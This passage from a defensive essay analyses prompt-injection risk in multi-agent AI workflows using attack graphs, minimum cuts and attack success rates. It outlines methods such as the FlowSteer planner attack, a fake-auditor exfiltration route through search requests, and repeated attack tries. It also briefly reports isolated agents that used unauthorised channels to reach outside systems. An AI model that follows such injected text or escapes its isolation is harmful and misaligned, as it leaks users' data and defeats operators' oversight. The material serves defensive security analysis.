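Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, compared several ways of choosing controls on seven attack graphs, based on documented types of attack such as ransomware and the theft of card data from shops. The graphs had between 6 and 30 nodes, and with three or four budgets for each there were 27 cases in total. Their controls make a link harder to use without closing it. The risk under a set of controls s is the attacker's chance of success on the best remaining route:

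R(s) = max over routes of the product of pₑ(s) for each link e on the route,

where pₑ(s) is the chance that the attacker gets past link e.

Reducing the risk here still requires a cut, although the problem looks quite different from a minimum cut. Malacaria and Zhang set pₑ to 1 for any link without a control, so a single route without controls gives R = 1 however well the defender protects the others. To lower R, the defender has to put a control on at least one link of every route, and those links form a cut. Any money left over should go to protecting whichever route is then easiest for the attacker.

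They compared the exact optimum with two simple rules. "Greedy" picks the strongest controls first and ignores where they are in the graph, while "coverage" picks the controls that apply to the most links and ignores their strength. Four language models also chose controls, using descriptions that rated each control high, medium or low. The models came close to the optimum on the four simplest graphs but fell behind on the others. The two simple rules were less consistent. This greedy rule is much cruder than the one from the hitting set problem, which counts the open routes again after each choice, so its weak results aren't evidence against the hitting set rule.

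The optimum necessarily had the lowest risk score in every case, because it is chosen to minimise that score. The authors say that real values for the strength of controls are rarely available, and they produced theirs by converting the ratings into numbers. The comparison therefore shows how much a defender loses by ignoring part of the graph, assuming the graph and the numbers are right, but it doesn't show that the optimum would stop more real attacks.

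Malacaria and Zhang also had a panel of four language models rate each set of controls from 1 to 6, without saying who had chosen it. The optimum averaged 4.82, coverage 3.91, greedy 3.55 and a deliberately poor choice 1.76. These ratings look like independent support for the optimum, but they turned out to be fragile:

- **Size.** Agreement between the ratings and the calculated risk was strong on the smallest graph (a rank correlation of −0.87, where −1 is perfect agreement) and weak on the largest (−0.27). Claude's choices were the closest of the four models' to the optimum, yet the panel rated them the lowest of the four.
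- **Labels.** Calling the poor choice "optimal defender" raised its average from 1.76 to 3.44. In a version that asked for numerical scores and didn't mention risk reduction, the mislabelled poor choice averaged 5.30, ahead of the real optimum at 4.74.
- **The graph.** When the panel saw neither the graph nor the names of the controls, it rated greedy the highest, at 5.42.

The panel included models such as ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, so the scores may be out of date. Still, a company that asks a chatbot to judge its plan should at least provide the graph and leave out the word "optimal". It would do better to ask the chatbot for a program that finds the best plan. All four models wrote solvers that found the optimum on random graphs of 10 to 90 nodes whenever they finished. Two of the solvers sometimes ran out of time on the larger graphs,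 but many agent workflows are smaller than those.

### The claim that 2% of exposures matter most

Companies that sell attack-path software often say that a small share of weaknesses accounts for most of the danger. The best-known figure comes from a 2023 report by one of these companies, XM Cyber, and the research firm Cyentia Institute. According to the report, about 2% of exposures were on choke points, where many routes to important assets meet, and about three quarters were on dead ends, which don't lead to any important assets. The sample was large, at tens of millions of exposures, but it came from XM Cyber's own product.

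Even if the count is accurate, the percentage depends heavily on what the software counts as an exposure. If a scanner starts reporting thousands of harmless findings, the share of exposures on choke points will fall even though the network hasn't changed. And 2% can still be a lot of work, since a company with 10,000 exposures would have 200 to fix.

Fixing the 2% also doesn't necessarily close the routes. On the office assistant, closing the five links with the highest choke-point scores left route 2-9 open. A seller would need to report how many routes to important assets were still open after the fixes, and ideally whether testers could still get through.

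Other evidence does support the idea that danger is concentrated. In the organisation Dunagan and colleagues studied, 78 changes more than halved the number of risky machines, and Ngo's network of 1.2 million links had a minimum cut of eight. Neither result came from sales material, although Microsoft was developing a security product that collected the data Heat-ray needs. However, both are measurements on a graph, and both come from networks where permissions had piled up for years. A new agent workflow with nine links has had no time to accumulate forgotten permissions, so there is less reason to expect a few easy fixes to remove most of the danger.

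### Guarding the vital areas of a nuclear plant

Nuclear security used the same reasoning before computer security did. Since the 1970s, analysts in the United States have used fault trees to decide which parts of a nuclear plant need the most protection against sabotage, a process called vital area identification. The International Atomic Energy Agency published a guide to it in 2012.

The top event is a release of radiation, and the basic events are acts of sabotage, such as disabling a pump. The analysts then replace each act with the room where a saboteur could carry it out. Suppose an invented plant has two cooling pumps, in rooms A and B, either of which is enough to cool the reactor, and the power cables for both run through room C. Then

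```
loss of cooling = C + A·B
```

The saboteur has to get into C, or into both A and B. The plant can therefore protect C and A, or C and B, and it will choose whichever pair is easier to guard.

Working with rooms makes the problem much smaller, because one locked door protects everything behind it. The method also leaves out the failure rates that safety engineers normally put into a fault tree, because a saboteur can disable two pumps on purpose, however unlikely they are to fail together by chance.

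Like guarding any minimal path set, guarding C and A preserves one complete working system, in this case a pump and its power. The analyst can therefore start from what must keep working instead of imagining every attack on it. For the office assistant, this means choosing a few restrictions that are enough to keep the records in, such as denying access to any agent that can send data out, and then making sure nobody can undo those restrictions.

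Regulators still use the method, which shows that experts find it workable but is little evidence of how many attacks it has prevented. Sabotage of nuclear plants is rare, and the plants keep their lists of vital areas secret.

### From permissions to persuasion

The practices that made Heat-ray usable apply to agents almost unchanged. A company can propose a few changes, let the people who do the work refuse them, use each refusal to estimate how disruptive such changes would be, and recalculate which changes to propose. It can group the proposals by credential or tool so that staff don't have to consider links one by one. It will also have to repeat the process, because an Active Directory configuration drifts from its intended state even when nobody attacks it, and an agent workflow changes whenever someone connects a new tool.

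What the organisation gave up also has close equivalents in agent workflows. A server that thousands of people can administer is like an agent with far more access than its task needs. A powerful account that logs in to an ordinary desktop is like an agent with broad permissions that opens a stranger's email, because both expose something valuable where an attacker can reach it. The remedies are also alike. Operators can restrict the powerful agent to material from trusted sources, and they can give a scheduled job a temporary credential for its one task instead of a permanent one.

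The analogy fails for links that carry text. Active Directory stores permissions as database entries, so when an administrator removes Alice from a group, she loses the rights she had through that membership, and an attacker can't restore the membership by sending the server a persuasive message. Similarly, a properly installed patch for a known software flaw stops that particular attack. Prompt injection has no such patch. An email filter or an extra warning in the agent's instructions stops some attacks, but the link stays open, and an attacker can try again with different wording.

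The office assistant has links of both kinds. Ordinary software can enforce restrictions on links 5 and 6, which lead out of memory, and on the exits, 8 and 9, so the experience with Active Directory applies to them fairly directly. But no permission setting can block a fake auditor's requests on link 3 while allowing honest ones, so a company can either remove that link entirely or try to make the Planner harder to fool.

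This is another good reason, besides cost, to prefer {5, 6} or {8, 9} to {1, 2}. If the company kept email and the web and put filters on links 1 and 2, a calculation borrowed from network security would treat both links as closed, even though the filters only made them harder to use.

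## Links the graph misses

The company can test a weak filter on link 1 because that link is in the graph, but nobody can test or close a link the graph leaves out. Premise (a) is that the graph includes every link that matters, and network security researchers have directly tested an attack graph on this point.

### A test against human attackers

Sommestad and Sandström's *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (2015) compared MulVAL's predictions with what two teams of attackers achieved. The teams, from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the Swedish armed forces, had 48 hours to break into the networks of eight fictitious organisations with 199 monitored machines, using only publicly available tools and known exploits. Scripts simulated employees who clicked every link and opened every attachment. MulVAL used the firewall settings and results from the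 Nexpose vulnerability scanner to predict which machines an outsider could take over completely.

| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Taken over | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 | 29% |

The attackers did better against the machines MulVAL had ruled out, which made up 34 of the 40 they took over. A defender who had used the graph to decide which machines to leave undefended would have ignored those 34. The 74 machines that the attackers could supposedly take over but didn't are much weaker evidence against the graph, since the attackers may have run out of time or never tried the right attack.

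Two mistakes caused this result. On all 34 machines, Nexpose had missed the flaws that the attackers used. When Sommestad and Sandström added those flaws by hand, MulVAL still found only 7 of the 34, because its rules gave a remote attacker only an ordinary user's rights, while these flaws gave full control. With both mistakes corrected, MulVAL predicted all 40 takeovers (all but one, according to the paper's conclusion), but it also predicted takeovers of most of the machines that survived.

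A single unreported Windows flaw accounted for 24 of the 40 takeovers, so the test provides less evidence than its 199 machines suggest. A better scanner alone would not have fixed the predictions, since MulVAL still missed 27 of the 40 takeovers with every missing flaw added. Other scanners also miss flaws. In *A quantitative evaluation of vulnerability scanning*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2011) tested seven on a network of 28 machines and concluded that automated scanning can't find every vulnerability, even with login details for the machines. Sommestad and Sandström cite that work for the estimate that scanners detect about half.

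Both of MulVAL's mistakes were about weaknesses in machines. The connections between machines were easy to find because firewall settings list them. Agent workflows have roughly the opposite problem. A defender doesn't need a list of flaws, because they can assume that any model may follow injected text, but no settings file lists every way that text can get from one agent to another.

### Where undrawn links come from

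NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* sorts workflows by how much the model decides. In a fixed chain, the designer knows every step in advance. If the model picks between fixed branches, there are more routes, but the designer can still list them all. Once the model can freely choose tools and revise its plan, the workflow can loop, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of steps and may have no limit.

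This makes methods that list routes, such as ATAG's scoring, unworkable, but it doesn't affect a minimum cut, which needs only the list of links. NVIDIA also warns that in a looping workflow, untrusted text can spread to any later component. That is more serious for cuts, because the defender may have to assume that almost every part is connected to every other.

Some links are in the code but are easy to overlook. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short program with a research agent that searches the web and a second agent that can send email. One line lets the research agent hand its task to the email agent. Another attaches a shared session, which carries information from one agent's run into another's. Neither line looks like a call between parts of the program, so conventional analysis can miss both links. The session also keeps its contents, so a web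 page one agent reads today can influence an email another sends next week.

Other links run through things people don't think of as part of the workflow, such as the shared cache in the Cline attack. A shared folder or code repository can also link two agents if one writes to it and the other reads from it. Agents can also create such channels themselves. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents meant to be isolated communicated through unauthorised channels in July 2026 and gained access to outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face.

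### When a planner draws the graph

In some systems the graph doesn't exist until a request arrives. A planner model splits the request into subtasks, assigns them to agents and decides which agent passes its results to which. *FLOWSTEER* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens if an attacker can add text to the request but can't change anything else.

Researchers added misleading arguments to 108 analysis tasks and ran each task twice, once with the workflow planned for the original request and once with a new plan. The new workflows scored only about 0.6 for similarity to the originals. Some of that difference may arise because a planner can produce different plans for the same request. Either way, a cut computed for one plan may leave an attack route open in the next.

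The FlowSteer attack adds a false argument, written in an authoritative tone and aimed at an influential subtask. It also adds advice on organising the work so that the argument spreads. With GPT-4o-mini as both planner and agents, the final answer supported the false claim in 66% of tasks, compared with 30% for a plain misleading argument. On three other models, FlowSteer succeeded in 52% to 64% of tasks.

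Most of the attack's effect came from the false argument. Without the advice on organisation, the attack still succeeded in 57% of tasks on GPT-4o-mini, and it did slightly better on Gemini 2.5 Flash than with the advice. On Qwen 3.5 Flash, randomly chosen advice worked better than the attacker's (61% against 52%). So an attacker can disturb the plan, but there is only weak evidence that they can reliably get the graph they want. All four models are also weaker than today's best, and a wrong answer is less harmful than a payment or a leak.

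The tests of defences are more useful for deciding where to put a control. G-Safeguard, which inspects and repairs the workflow after the planner has built it, reduced FlowSteer's success rate on GPT-4o-mini only from 66% to 64%, and on Gemini the rate rose from 64% to 73%. Li and colleagues did better by rewriting the request before the planner read it, which lowered the rates to 35% on GPT-4o-mini and 31% on Gemini.

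A company that wants a cut to hold for every plan can fix in advance which agents, tools and credentials a plan may use. It can then draw every link those permissions allow, whether or not the current plan uses it. The resulting graph is much denser, and fewer cuts work on it.

### A tenth link in the office assistant

Suppose a developer lets the office assistant's Planner send search requests to the Researcher, and nobody adds this link, link 10, to the graph. A developer could easily make this change because a planner is more useful when it can request research.

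Four pairs of links were enough to protect the customer records: {5, 6}, {6, 8}, {8, 9} and {1, 2}. Closing {6, 8} works only if the Researcher never sees a record and the Planner has no way to send data out. Link 10, which carries search requests from the Planner to the Researcher, lets the records leak even when the company has closed links 6 and 8. The fake auditor's request reaches the Planner over links 1 and 3, and the Planner fetches the records over link 5. The Planner then puts a customer's details into a search request, and the Researcher sends them out in a web address over link 9.

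Link 10 creates four new minimal attack sets: {2, 5, 9, 10}, {1, 3, 5, 9, 10}, {1, 4, 5, 9, 10} and {1, 3, 6, 9, 10}. Defending {6, 8} doesn't block the first three, because they contain neither link. The other three pairs still block every attack, because each new set includes link 9, at least one of links 1 and 2, and at least one of links 5 and 6. Before anyone knew about link 10, there was no reason to prefer {8, 9} to {6, 8} on cost, since both cost 5.

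### Cuts that survive missing links

The three pairs hold because each closes every known link of one kind: out of the sources, out of the protected data, or into the sinks.

Any path the attacker's text takes starts with a link out of a source. If controls close all of those links, the text can't reach an undrawn link elsewhere. Likewise, protected records that can't leave storage can't cross an undrawn link between two agents. Every leak ends with a link into a sink, so if controls close all of those links, an undrawn link elsewhere can move records around the workflow but can't get them out.

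Each kind of cut can therefore fail in only one way:

- A cut at the sources fails only if an undrawn link starts at a source.
- A cut at the data fails only if an undrawn link starts where the data is stored.
- A cut at the sinks fails only if an undrawn link ends at a sink.

Only a cut that closes every link of at least one kind is safe against every possible omission inside the workflow. If a cut leaves open at least one link of each kind, the attacker's text can enter some agent, the records can enter some agent, and some agent has an exit. Undrawn links that join those agents are then enough to produce a leak.

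The office assistant has twelve defensive cut sets for the customer records. Three survive any undrawn internal link that doesn't lead out of memory, and a single such link is enough to defeat each of the other nine:

| Links to close | Cost | An undrawn link that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| {5, 6} | 3 | None |
| {6, 8} | 5 | Planner to Researcher |
| {8, 9} | 5 | None |
| {5, 7, 9} | 6 | Researcher to Reader |
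| {2, 4, 8} | 12 | Planner to Researcher |
| {2, 4, 5, 7} | 13 | Planner to Researcher |
| {1, 6, 7} | 14 | Planner to Researcher |
| {1, 7, 9} | 14 | Researcher to Reader |
| {3, 4, 6, 7} | 14 | Planner to Researcher |
| {3, 4, 7, 9} | 14 | Researcher to Memory |
| {1, 2} | 16 | None |
| {2, 3, 4} | 16 | Reader to Researcher |

A cut can still be useful if the graph is incomplete. A company can rank cuts by cost and by which omissions from the graph would defeat them, and it doesn't need to find every internal channel to do so. If it cuts at the exits, for example, it needs a complete list of exits but can be wrong about nearly everything else.

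The reply is weaker for a company that can't make any of the three cuts. An assistant that must read strangers' email, use customer records and send messages unsupervised needs at least one open link of each kind. The company then has to rely on a cut inside the workflow, which hidden links can bypass, or on controls that filter what passes along a link.

### Sources, exits and copies that nobody listed

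The other limit is that the lists of sources, exits and stored data can be incomplete, as ReLeak's less obvious exits showed. The office assistant's lists could have similar gaps. If the Planner also reads calendar invitations, which outsiders can write, {1, 2} fails. If the Reader loads images in the emails it opens, {8, 9} fails. If a nightly job copies the customer records to a folder that the Planner can search, {5, 6} fails.

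The exits are probably the easiest of these to defend when the list is incomplete, because software can block them by default. A network rule that allows outgoing connections only to a few approved addresses also blocks exits nobody thought of, as long as all traffic passes through it. It might not have stopped ReLeak's image exit, since a rule for a Microsoft product could easily have approved Bing.

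Stored data is also fairly manageable if it sits in one database, since somebody has to issue each credential used to read it. The main problem is copies of the data. Sources seem hardest, because a model may end up reading almost any field that an outsider can fill in.

Closing both {5, 6} and {8, 9} costs 8, half as much as closing {1, 2}. A leak then requires both an unlisted way out of storage and an unlisted exit. A single unlisted link could still provide both, such as an automatic backup from memory to a folder that outsiders can read.

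### Graphs from documents, code and recorded runs

A company can draw its graph from design documents, from code and configuration, or from records of what the agents did. Design documents are the quickest place to start, and they may cover human steps and outside services that are missing from the code. But they describe what the designers intended, and the software may behave differently, as Copilot's code sandbox did.

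Code is closer to what runs, but the analysis has to understand the software framework that connects the agents. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) tried CodeQL, a widely used general code analyser, which caught only about 7% of the defects in a set of agent workflows because programs often assemble the workflow through a series of calls, so no single piece of code contains the whole graph. The paper's own tool, built for six agent frameworks, caught 84% overall but only 76% on LangGraph, one of the six. These figures count defects, so the share of links that such tools miss could be higher or lower.

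Wang and colleagues extract a graph that includes every transfer the program permits, because nobody can predict which ones the model will choose. The graph may include too many links, which is safer than too few. In 5,399 real programs, they found 238 risks of untrusted input reaching a powerful tool through an agent. Their method covers programs written with any of five agent frameworks and leaves out finished products such as Claude Code.

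Even a perfectly extracted graph can miss links that it has no way to represent. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) counts an extracted graph as correct if it has an arrow wherever the workflow permits a move from one step to another, and nowhere else. Its types of step include model calls, tools and human approvals, but not memory. A note that the Reader saves on Monday and the Researcher reads on Thursday isn't a move between steps, so a graph that is correct by this definition could leave out the office assistant's route 1-4-6-9. The paper also warns that some frameworks let a workflow add agents while it runs, in which case someone has to check the graph again.

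Recorded runs can reveal links missing from the attack graph. A provenance graph, built while agents run, records which inputs each output was made from. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) builds one by recording where each value in a tool call came from, such as the user's request or an earlier tool's output. If it can't identify the origin, it treats the value as hostile, a sensible default when the list of sources may be incomplete.

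The quality of such graphs is hard to judge. *AgentTrails* (2026), which reconstructs them from ordinary logs, notes that there is no benchmark with known correct answers. *SafeFlow* (2026) uses a language model for part of the reconstruction and acknowledges that the evidence can differ from run to run.

The bigger problem is that a recording contains only the routes someone used. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson spent 1,700 hours testing programs that imitate attackers on a practice network. One program, Lore, consistently discovered every machine, while Caldera discovered 27% and Infection Monkey 23%. A graph based on Caldera's runs would have missed nearly three quarters of the machines. Recordings of ordinary office work may well miss more, since employees aren't looking for ways to steal data.

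*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the messages a configuration allows from those a workflow relies on when it runs. Its method ranks channels for monitoring and ignores any that were inactive in its runs on clean tasks. This is reasonable for deciding which busy channels to watch, but a graph for finding cuts should keep the inactive ones, because an attacker may use a channel that normal work never uses.

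When computing a cut, it makes sense to combine all three graphs and keep every link that appears in any of them. Differences between the graphs are useful too. A link that appears in the recordings but not in the code points to a hidden channel. A recording would have revealed link 10 the first time the Planner asked for a search. A link that the code permits but no run has used in months may be a permission that the company can withdraw with almost no disruption, like the forgotten administrator rights that Heat-ray found.

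## What a cut means when each model may or may not comply

Even a complete graph shows only where an attacker's text can go, not how often the model at the far end of a link will act on it. The model may follow an injected instruction on one try and ignore it on the next. Once links have probabilities, two premises need re-examining: premise (b), that a control closes its link, and premise (d), that closing every route is the right aim.

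### What a link's probability depends on

For a link e, let

pₑ(k) = the chance that the attacker's text crosses e and takes effect within k tries, given that it has reached the start of e.

For link 3 of the office assistant, this is the chance that the Reader turns the fake auditor's request into a task for the Planner. The number is hard to interpret without the model version, the task, the attack text and k, because changing any one of them can change it greatly.

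An attack success rate reported under one model's name can cover two models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 comes with a classifier that hands requests resembling hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a developer's account of how it tested a model) reports a set of coding tests in which 56.87% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Every success came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. The 56.87% is clearly an average over two models that behaved very differently, though this isn't a clean comparison because the classifier decided which model got each request.

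How well a model resists attack depends on the task in ways that are hard to predict. Against a fixed list of known attacks, Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a computer through the screen (4.1% attack success within 15 tries) and resisted well on coding tasks (0.3%). Against a program that learns to write better attacks, the order reversed, with 0.07% of attempts succeeding on screen tasks and 9.26% on coding tasks.

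Rankings of models can also reverse between tests. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Sol, the most capable of the three, appeared the most vulnerable. Anthropic's July 2026 system card reports the opposite order on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, where attackers succeeded within 15 tries 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

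### Success rates in 2026

Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks that people had submitted to public competitions. The version in the September card has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which end in harms such as stolen data or unwanted payments. Anthropic gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once:

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
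| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not given | not given | 9.2% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best of the other companies' models, most of which scored between 24% and 53% within 15 tries. The Claude models ran without their special protections against injection. On the July version of the benchmark, Opus 5 scored 0.2% for one try and 2.0% for 15. Both figures at least doubled in two months, after Gray Swan added attacks and scenarios and began testing the model together with its fallback.

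The published figures for some newer models are less informative. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, so 2.87% succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). *FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. A single percentage like OpenAI's is hard to use in a graph because it doesn't show how fast the risk grows with repeated attempts. Of the four developers VentureBeat compared in spring 2026, only Anthropic published that information.

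All of these tests use attacks written in advance. Gray Swan also has an attacking program, Shade, that learns from its failures. Anthropic reports results for two versions, both of which practised on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test, with 200 tries at each. The models in this table reasoned before answering, and the probes are detectors that inspect a tool's results before the model acts on them.

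| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes | Scenarios broken despite probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% with no change to the model, the scenarios or the number of tries. A defender who had assigned a link a probability of 0.03 would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than thirty once someone trained a better attacker. Developers have a similar problem with their own tests. OpenAI trained its own attacking model because its latest models had saturated the common robustness tests (*GPT-Red*, 2026).

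Anthropic calls the Shade test highly permissive because real attackers usually risk detection with every try and don't know the target deployment. This is a fair point for a workflow that one company built for itself, but it is less reassuring for a mass-market product, which an attacker can buy and practise on in private.

### Ten tries and a hundred tries

Suppose a filter on link 1 misses each hostile email with 5% probability, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k hostile emails gets past it is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 5% for one email, 40% for ten and 99.4% for a hundred.

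Real tries against the same filter are not independent. Two groups of companies could each have filters that miss 5% of attacks on average. In the first group, every filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each attack email. In the second, one filter in twenty misses every attack and the rest miss none. After a hundred tries per company, the attacker would have got past 99.4% of the filters in the first group but only 5% in the second.

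Measured results fall in between. If tries were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% for one try would become 38% within 15, but Anthropic reports 20.0%. For an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 4.7% for one try, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred, where independence would give 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The formula therefore overestimates how much repeated tries raise the success rate across many targets. This is little reassurance to an individual company, because it doesn't know whether it is one of the easy targets.

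An attacker can also make many tries at once. A single mailing to a company with 200 assistants is 200 tries. If each try had a 0.1% chance of success, the rate for Fable 5.1, and the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 18%.

Noticing failed attempts helps a lot. If each failure has a chance d of alerting someone who stops the attacker for good, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

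p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With p = 5% and d = 20%, this comes to 21%, however many tries the attacker had planned. Logs can limit k in this way. Stopping the attacker for good is hard, because if one sender's address is blocked, they will use another.

A filter therefore only lowers the chance that an attack crosses a link, while an enforced control can remove the link. If the Planner's credential can't read the customer records, p is 0 for that link, no matter how many times an attacker tries. Enforced controls can have bugs, as Copilot's code sandbox did, but the company can find and fix them, while nobody can list all the wordings that fool a model.

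A long run of failed attacks doesn't turn a filter into an enforced control either. In June, Willison (2026) discussed a case where 6,000 attempts had failed, but still advised against production systems in which an injection could do irreversible damage. If future attempts resemble those 6,000 and are independent, their success rate is probably below 0.05% (the usual 95% limit, 3 divided by 6,000). That limit doesn't apply to a new kind of attack, and the results for Opus 5 show how much a new kind can change the success rate.

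For premise (b), this means only enforced controls should count as closing a link when someone computes a cut. A link with a filter should stay in the graph with a lower probability.

### The likeliest route and the total risk

If each link's probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, the probability that a whole route works is the product of its links' probabilities. For the office assistant, we use invented values: 1 for link 1, which always delivers the attacker's email, 0.1 for link 2, 0.3 for link 3, 0.5 for link 4, 0.2 for link 5, 0.4 for link 6, 0.2 for link 7, and 0.5 for links 8 and 9. Route 1-3-8 is the most likely of the six to work, with probability 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, followed by route 1-4-6-9 at 0.10.

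On a larger graph, software can find the most likely route without listing every route. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the software gives each link a length of −ln pₑ and looks for the shortest route. A link with pₑ = 1 has length 0, one with pₑ = 0.5 has length 0.69, and one with pₑ = 0 is infinitely long. No length is negative, so standard shortest-path algorithms can find the route quickly. A filter makes a link longer, and a working enforced control makes it infinitely long.

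The chance that *any* route works is harder to calculate. Adding up the probabilities of the six routes gives 0.38, which is too high because cases where two routes work are counted twice. Treating the routes as independent gives 0.33, which is also too high because they share links. A program can find the exact answer by checking all 512 patterns of open and closed links and adding up the probabilities of those that contain a complete route. If the links open and close independently, the total is 0.304.

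Each additional link doubles the number of patterns. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing this probability exactly is #P-hard. #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist. If every link has probability ½, all 2ⁿ patterns of n links are equally likely, so the total risk is the number of patterns that contain a route, divided by 2ⁿ. A fast method for #P-hard problems would also solve every problem in NP quickly, because counting the solutions shows whether there are any.

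A program can still estimate the risk by opening or closing each link at random according to its probability, checking for a route, and repeating. Ten thousand repetitions give the office assistant's risk to within about one percentage point, which is far more precise than anyone's knowledge of the link probabilities.

*Most Vulnerable Attack Trace in a Probabilistic Attack Graph*, by Lin, Zhang and colleagues, instead calculates risk one node at a time. It multiplies the probabilities at an AND node. At an OR node, it multiplies the probabilities that each way in fails and subtracts the product from 1. This gives 0.314 for the office assistant, which is slightly too high because the rule treats the ways into a node as independent even when they share an earlier link. The error can be much larger. If a link with probability 0.5 led to ten agents that were all certain to reach an exit, the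 rule would give a risk of 0.999 instead of 0.5.

Loops also complicate this rule, because when two agents send each other messages, each one's probability depends on the other's. Lin and colleagues look for the loop-free part of the graph with the highest probability. In the worst case, the running time of their exact method grows with the factorial of the number of OR nodes, though they expect real graphs to be much easier. Random sampling avoids this problem because each link in a sample is either open or closed, and a loop can't create a route by itself.

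### Learning from what has already happened

A Bayesian attack graph handles shared links correctly and can also take in evidence. Each node is a yes-or-no variable, such as "the attacker's text is in memory", with a table of its probabilities for every combination of the nodes that lead to it. The probability of any complete state of affairs is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | the nodes that lead to xᵢ).

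Bayes' rule then updates every node's probability when someone observes one of the nodes. Suppose the office assistant's network log shows that the Researcher has requested an attacker's address. The instruction came from either a web page or a note planted in the memory. With the probabilities above, the chance that the memory holds a planted note rises from 50% to 82%, so the company should clean the memory before dealing with web pages, an order of priority that a minimum cut doesn't provide.

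This method requires many probabilities. A node with five others leading to it needs a table of 32, and most companies would be guessing at all of them. The standard form also doesn't allow loops, which agent workflows often have.

### Which link to close first

Reliability engineers have a measure of how much each part matters, named after Zygmunt Birnbaum, who proposed it in the late 1960s. For a link e, the Birnbaum importance is

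I(e) = (total risk if e is certainly open) − (total risk if e is certainly closed).

Closing the link today lowers the total risk by pₑ × I(e).

If an attack has two independent routes, one that succeeds with probability 0.90 and another with probability 0.05, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.905.

| Routes closed | Risk left |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.905 |
| Only the 0.90 route | 0.05 |
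| Only the 0.05 route | 0.90 |
| Both | 0 |

The importance is 0.95 for the likely route and 0.10 for the unlikely one. The only cut closes both routes but doesn't rank them, so a company following it could spend its first month's budget closing the unlikely route, which lowers the risk only from 0.905 to 0.90.

Completing the cut may not be worthwhile. If a successful attack costs $1 million, closing the likely route lowers the expected loss by $855,000, and then closing the unlikely one lowers it by another $50,000. If the control on the unlikely route costs $80,000, a company that cares only about expected loss should buy just the control on the likely route.

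The office assistant's nine links come out as follows, using the invented probabilities and the costs from the section on minimum cuts:

| Link | Probability | Importance | Total risk if closed | Fall in risk per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.055 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.269 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.196 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.279 | 0.013 |
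| 6 | 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.229 | 0.075 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.296 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.140 | 0.041 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.201 | 0.103 |

Link 9 gives the most for its cost. Once it is closed and the company recalculates, link 8 comes top, and closing both completes {8, 9}, the cheapest cut on the plain graph. Here the probabilities don't change the cut but do supply an order. (A company with a budget of exactly 4 should skip link 9 and buy link 8, which leaves a lower risk than any other set it could afford.)

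Link 2 has the second-highest importance, but defending it would reduce the risk only a little because the Researcher seldom opens a hostile page. The risk would rise quickly if the company started using the Researcher for much wider browsing, so link 2 is worth monitoring.

The order depends heavily on the probabilities. Closing link 9 lowers the risk by 0.2055 × p₉. If p₉ were 2.68%, the rate for Opus 5 against the earlier version of Shade, the risk would fall by less than 0.006, and link 9 would drop well down the list. At 90.93%, the rate against the stronger version, the risk would fall by 0.19. The minimum cut is {8, 9} either way, because computing it requires only the graph and the costs. I think such large changes in attack success rates from one version of a test to the next are a strong argument for starting from the cut and using probabilities only to order the work.

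### An attacker who moves to the open route

The two-route calculation assumes that the unlikely route still scores 0.05 after the likely route closes. Whether it does depends on what the score measures. If the score is low because few attackers try that route, closing the likely one gives more of them a reason to try it, as could have happened with ReLeak's exits.

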